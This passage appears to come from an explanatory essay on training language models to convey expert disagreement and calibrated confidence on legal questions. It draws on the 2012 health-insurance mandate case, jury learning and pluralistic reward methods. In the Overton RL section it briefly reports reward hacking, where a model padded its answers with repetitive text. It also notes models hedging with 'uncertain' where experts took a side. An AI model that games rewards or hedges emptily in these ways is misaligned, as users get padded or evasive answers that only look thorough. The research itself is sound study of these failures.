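Other variants change what the model states or the target it learns from. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) bases the target partly on how often the model answers a question correctly over several attempts. More attempts give a better estimate of the model's reliability, but if the answer key contains only the majority's answer, more attempts provide no information about the minority.

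### The cost of listing several answers

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR from one answer with a probability to three different answers, each with its own probability. The reward is one point for each answer that appears in the answer key, minus the average of the three Brier penalties. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis a probability of 0.4 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each.

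They tested the method on DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which the answer key for each patient can contain several plausible diagnoses. Compared with sampling three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR, the new method raised the average number of correct diagnoses per patient from 0.65 to 0.77, but the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55 to 43 per cent. In the other two tests, first-answer accuracy rose, from 17 to 19 per cent on HotpotQA questions with missing passages and from 27 to 48 per cent on programming problems.

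On the HotpotQA questions, the calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30 per cent of the time. A total of 1 would be correct for Tom's question, which has only two possible answers, but a question about the best legal ground for a claim could have many, and a total of 1 would then make the listed answers look too likely.

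### What a legal version would need

None of these studies trained a model on the answers of several lawyers. A legal version of Li and colleagues' experiment would first have to define the population. The question given to the model should name the group and the date, since a new precedent could change how lawyers' answers divide. The question might be, "What share of contract lawyers practising in this state in 2026 would call the contract valid?" If the question didn't name the group, a reader could mistake an answer of 0.7 for the probability that the contract is legally valid.

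The developer would then have to assign questions to members of that group at random. If tax questions went only to lawyers who work for the tax authority, the model would learn how those lawyers answer and present their views as those of the whole group. The lawyers would also need to answer separately, because discussion can hide disagreement.

One answer per question could be enough for training if there were many questions, but collecting the answers would still take a lot of lawyers' time. At half an hour per question, 50,000 questions would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one lawyer.

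Testing requires several answers to each question. If m lawyers answer independently and a share p of the group would say yes, the standard error of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/m). For a 70–30 split, that is 26 percentage points with three lawyers, 10 points with 20 lawyers, and 5 points with 100. Three lawyers per question would therefore give an imprecise estimate for any single question, though averages over hundreds of questions would be more precise.

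Existing court records could supply some of the training data. Where a court assigns cases to single judges at random, as the New York Immigration Court mostly did, each decision comes from a judge drawn at random from a defined pool. A Brier reward on those decisions would train a model to estimate the chance that a randomly assigned judge would grant a claim, provided the model's input did not identify the judge. But Fischman's sample of 2,593 claims is small for this purpose, and the developer would need case files from before each decision.

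Votes from courts with several judges are a less suitable source. A developer could use one randomly chosen judge's vote as the key for each case, but a model trained on these votes would learn how often judges dissent after conferring, not how often they would disagree if each decided alone.

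## Ways to represent reasonable dissent

Even an honestly stated probability can mislead a reader who doesn't know what it refers to. In a legal answer, "70 per cent" could mean the speaker's confidence that the correct legal answer is yes, the share of experts who say yes, or the chance that a court will say yes. These numbers were far apart in June 2012, when the Supreme Court was about to rule on whether Congress could require most Americans to have health insurance, a requirement known as the individual mandate.

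### One question, three percentages

Bloomberg News surveyed constitutional law professors at 12 leading law schools about the mandate. According to HeraldNet's *Health law is valid but will be overturned, scholars predict* (2012), 19 of the 21 who replied said that the Court should uphold the mandate if it followed precedent, but only eight predicted that it would. Five expected the Court to strike the mandate down, and eight called the outcome a toss-up. In another survey, reported in Peralta's *Survey* (2012), 38 former clerks of the sitting justices and 18 lawyers who had argued before the Court gave the mandate, on average, a 57 per cent chance of being struck down.

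| What the number measures | Value in June 2012 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer's confidence that the law permits the mandate | Near 100% for Christina Whitman, a professor who called it "a very easy case" | A better legal argument |
| Share of experts who say that precedent supports the mandate | 90% (19 of 21) | Asking other experts |
| Chance that the Court will uphold the mandate | 43% | New information about the justices |

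The chance of survival had been 65 per cent in March, before the justices heard the case. Between the two surveys, the justices' hostile questions changed what lawyers expected, although the precedents stayed the same. A critic accused the professors of failing to predict the courts. In *Did the Law Professors Blow It in the Health Care Case?*, Koppelman (2014), one of the 21, replies that many of them had made no prediction and had said only that the mandate was valid under existing doctrine.

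Confusing these numbers can be expensive. Suppose an insurer could spend $10 million on a plan that would save it $40 million if the mandate fell. If the insurer took 90 per cent as the chance that the mandate would survive, it would expect the plan to save only $4 million and would not buy it. But if the mandate has a 57 per cent chance of falling, the plan saves $22.8 million on average, which is more than it costs.

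The Supreme Court upheld the health insurance mandate by five votes to four. The University of Virginia's *Faculty Experts React to Supreme Court Decision on Health Care* (2012) quotes the law professor Richard Bonnie as explaining that the chief justice's opinion relied on Congress's power to tax. Five justices, including the chief justice, rejected the argument that had dominated the debate, which was that the mandate regulated interstate commerce. An answer key that recorded only "valid" would omit the split vote, the legal basis for the ruling, and the rejected argument.

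### Five formats for an answer

A model could have answered the question in several ways before the ruling.

| Format | Possible answer in June 2012 | How a developer could check or reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "The Court has a 43% chance of upholding the mandate." | Compare forecasts with rulings in many cases, using a proper scoring rule |
| Distribution over named experts | "Of the 21 professors who replied to Bloomberg, 19 say that precedent supports the mandate." | Ask other members of the same group |
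| Ruling with a reasoned dissent | "The mandate is valid. Dissent: a power to regulate commerce is not a power to make people take part in it." | Score the ruling and the dissent separately |
| Map of issues | "Precedent reads the commerce power broadly but has not dealt with people who buy nothing. The penalty may also count as a tax." | Give credit for each issue and for marking where the answer depends on judgement |
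| Statement that either result is open | "The legal sources permit the Court to uphold the mandate or strike it down." | Ask experts whether accepted sources support both results |

The probability suits the insurer but gives no reasons. The distribution shows how isolated a view is, but only if the answer also states the exact question asked. For example, Bloomberg asked about precedent, so a professor could have said yes while believing that the courts had misread the Constitution in those cases. Polling several models is not a cheaper substitute for polling experts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, finds that models disagree with one another much less than people do, even across different model families and prompts.

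A written dissent gives the minority's reasons, which a percentage leaves out. If the dissent's quality earned a separate reward, the policy would keep training on arguments for the minority's answer, which become rarer under a binary reward. The developer would need to prevent the policy from writing weak dissents that make its ruling look good, perhaps by having lawyers who hold the minority view grade them.

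Some evidence suggests that models can read dissents as well as they read majority opinions. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models' classifications of both kinds of text with those of three human annotators. The mismatches were spread evenly between the two kinds. Every model agreed with the annotators more often when it read the majority opinion and the dissent together, as the annotators had.

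The map of issues is the only one of the five formats designed to show how a conclusion could still hold if its main argument failed. The mandate needed only one valid source of power, so if a lawyer gave the commerce argument a 35 per cent chance and the tax argument an independent 20 per cent chance, its chance of being upheld would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.8, or 48 per cent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that users in such cases may need "a brief map of the gray zone" that explains why the case could be decided either way. A reward for such maps should not depend heavily on the final result, because the LEGIT experiment suggests that a policy rewarded that way may leave out issues it could get wrong.

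The claim that the law allows either result is the hardest to verify, since neither a ruling nor a vote can confirm it. The eight professors who answered "toss-up" were predicting the justices' votes, not saying that the law was open. If someone has encoded the relevant law, software can flag some open cases, such as those that Horty's model classes as permitted or that Catala reports as conflicts. Drafters sometimes leave law open on purpose. Xu and colleagues note that the European Convention's wording was deliberately flexible so that courts could adapt its interpretation to conditions in each country.

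### Three forms of pluralism

AI alignment research has related terms for models that serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of views the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. To find these answers, a developer could survey people, group similar replies, and poll again to remove any with too little support.

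A *steerable* model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that the user picks. In law, the viewpoint could be a method of interpretation. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list textualism, originalism and purposivism among the methods that developers could choose for an AI system. A test of steerability must check the reasoning as well as the conclusion, because a purposivist argument can reach the same result as a textualist one. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which tested models on organisations' decisions, found that in one field models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's reasoning.

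A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It is useful for simulating a survey but risky for giving advice. If 100 clients had each asked such a model about the mandate, about 90 would have heard that precedent supported it and 10 that it did not, and none would have heard the other answer. A model that states the distribution gives all 100 clients the same information.

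Alignment training seems to move models away from this third form. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of models' and the public's answers to survey questions, with 0 meaning that the two match. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it. The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the survey questions were about opinions and personality rather than law.

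### Choosing a jury

A distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of people explicit. It trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate the toxicity of a new online comment. A moderator then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women split evenly among four ethnic groups. The software draws matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings, repeats the draw 100 times and returns a middle verdict. It also shows each juror's predicted vote and can find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the result.

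Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The share of non-white members was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the original data, and the juries changed an average of 13.6 per cent of a standard classifier's verdicts. The changes were mainly to verdicts on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46 per cent of the time on the comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37 per cent on the rest. The model that predicted individual jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62 rating points, compared with 1.05 for a classifier trained on combined ratings.

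A legal version could give seats to textualists and purposivists, or to lawyers who act for claimants and for defendants. Modelling individuals would preserve disagreements within each group, but each lawyer would have to answer many questions first. The jurors would supply only votes, so a separate step would have to produce the reasons. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could use a jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people affected can object to it, as parties in an American court can challenge the removal of jurors.

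Someone also has to decide how to combine the jurors' views. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this. If juror i gives an answer a satisfaction score jᵢ, the combined score of n jurors is

w = [(1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, w is the ordinary average. At α = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows further, it approaches the score of the least satisfied juror. Suppose a model writes a one-sided defence of the mandate, and 19 lawyers score it at 1 and two at 0.1. Another answer adds a fair dissent, and all 21 lawyers score it at 0.8.

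| α | One-sided answer | Answer with a dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Very large | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For the same set of lawyers' opinions, a reward based on the average would train the model to omit the dissent, while a reward with α set to 2 would train it to include the dissent.

### Reward models with several peaks

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, so an answer that half of the raters rate highly and half rate poorly looks the same as one that everybody finds mediocre. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a distribution that can have several peaks. The model starts with random noise and turns it step by step into a score for the answer. It does this 32 times, and the resulting scores form the distribution.

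The team tested the model on chatbot answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. For 43 per cent of the answers, the helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points. The model's distributions were closer to people's helpfulness ratings than those of a baseline that guessed the same overall distribution for every answer. The average gap was 0.80 points for the model and 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness ratings, the baseline did slightly better on two of the three measures.

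The model produced separated peaks more often when people disagreed more. It did so for 63 per cent of answers with both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 38 per cent of answers whose ratings differed by no more than one point. Separated peaks are therefore a weak sign that a particular answer is contested.

Standard training also requires reducing the distribution to a single number, and Wang and colleagues use the average. A divisive answer with scores of 4, 4, 0 and 0 then earns the same reward as a mediocre one with four scores of 2. For choosing among finished answers, they also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the average, which lowers the divisive answer to 1.2 and leaves the mediocre one at 2. This improved selection slightly on their benchmarks, but as a training reward it would penalise a legal answer for taking a side on a question that divides experts.

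A chatbot trained with the averaged scores reached 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 for one trained with the better of two ordinary reward models. The test does not measure whether minority views are preserved.

### Rewarding a range of views

A more direct approach is to reward a model for covering the range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) does this with data that pairs social situations with reference perspectives, most of which a language model wrote and people reviewed. The model being trained lists its own perspectives and then summarises them. A small model matches each listed perspective with at most one reference. The reward gives up to 1.5 points for the share of references matched, up to 0.3 for listing perspectives that differ from one another, and up to 0.2 for format.

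Training raised the average match between Qwen3-8B's answers and the references from 21.0 to 47.2 per cent. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, reached 39.2 per cent when asked for several perspectives. On OP-Bench, a test based on other questions, the trained model scored 0.428, while the untrained model scored 0.337 when asked for several perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 on OP-Bench, so some of the trained model's advantage over it on the first test came from training on similar data.

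When Fu and colleagues trained a smaller model without rewarding distinct perspectives, its answers kept getting longer and more repetitive, while how closely they matched the references barely changed. They call this reward hacking. A legal model could pad its answers in the same way, by restating one doubt as several.

The choice of references matters as much as the formula. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) explains that *OvertonBench* bases its references on human judgements, while *PluralEval* extracts them from real online discussions. For a legal question, the parties' briefs and any dissenting opinions would be natural sources. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every set of references depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible, and suggests a separate set for each group.

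### What makes a dissent reasonable

The political philosopher John Rawls offered a test based on the causes of a disagreement rather than the number of supporters on each side. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked why people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree, and called the causes the "burdens of judgment". The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree on what is relevant but weigh it differently. Concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's life experience affects their judgment. There may be different kinds of moral considerations on both sides, and no set of institutions has room for every value. Prejudice and self-interest also cause disagreement, but Rawls did not count them among these burdens.

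Rawls was mainly explaining disagreements about religion and morality, but several of the burdens of judgment also apply to law. Whether Hart's toy car counts as a vehicle depends on how one reads a vague term, and judges who rank the same precedents differently are giving reasons different weight. On this account, a view can be reasonable even if only one person holds it, and popular opinion can be mere prejudice. A minimum level of support, as in Sorensen and colleagues' polling method, would exclude the lone dissenter. A rubric based on Rawls could require a dissent to use accepted sources, report them accurately, and identify which vague term it reads differently from the majority or which reasons it weighs differently.

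The health-care case shows how hard this test is to apply. Koppelman argues that the challenge nearly succeeded because of libertarian assumptions and party loyalty, which would make the challenge unreasonable in Rawls's sense. Its supporters would say they gave more weight to the limits on federal power. A grader needs a view of the legal merits to choose between these descriptions.

Polling experts raises a similar problem, because someone has to choose them. *Poll Shocker*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that Bloomberg had written to 131 professors and heard from only 21, whom the post's headline called liberal. If all 131 had replied, the share who thought that precedent supported the mandate could have been from 15 to 98 per cent. A model can't remove this uncertainty, but it can say who was polled and what share replied instead of writing "most experts".

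A minority view may also turn out to be right, or at least win in court. Koppelman recalls that nobody had thought of the constitutional objections to the health-care law while it was being drafted. The distinction between regulating activity and regulating inactivity appeared in July 2009, and many professors called the objections frivolous. Three years later, five justices accepted the distinction. Koppelman still thinks they were wrong, and the ruling does not refute him. But a client needed to hear the argument whether or not it was correct, and a model that dropped views with little support would have omitted it. Storing the argument with its level of support, and updating both, would avoid this.

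### False balance and empty hedging

A model should not present every fringe argument. If trained to present several views, it might tell a 20-year-old that lawyers disagree about whether he can be president. Fu and colleagues' data encourages this false balance, because they used a language model to add perspectives until every situation had at least five. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models struggle to do this.

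The reward can also penalise invented disagreement. Rewarding coverage alone does not do this, because adding a view never lowers the score. Suppose experts defend two answers to a question. A model that lists both, plus three absurd ones, covers every answer the experts defend, but only 40 per cent of its list is defensible. A model that gives only the majority's answer covers half of the defended answers, and its whole list is defensible. The F1 score, a standard way of combining coverage with the defensible share of the list, is 0.57 for the long list, 0.67 for the single answer and 1 for the two defensible answers alone. Training would also need settled questions, on which the best output is one answer with no dissent.

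Hedging is a related risk, since a model can safely write "experts disagree" about almost anything. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, the most common mismatch for most models was answering "uncertain" where a human annotator had picked a side. Requiring the model to state the share of experts on each side lets the developer penalize such caution. For example, experts might be unanimous on 93 of 100 questions and split 70 to 30 on the other seven. If the developer scores each stated share against one randomly chosen expert, a model that always says "50 per cent" has an average Brier penalty of 0.25, while a model that states the true shares averages about 0.015.

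### When the user needs a decision

Many users want to know what to do, and a list of views may not help them decide. A model can show dissent and still recommend an action. Li and colleagues point out that a developer can set a threshold that turns a predicted share into a decision. Jury learning also returns one verdict and shows the votes behind it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe judges who rule only on the dispute before them and avoid broad theory, so that later courts can return to the deeper question. A model could likewise give narrow advice and leave the legal debate open. In June 2012, it could have advised the insurer to buy the contingency plan because the mandate had a 57 per cent chance of being struck down, and added that 19 of the 21 professors who replied to Bloomberg thought precedent supported the mandate.
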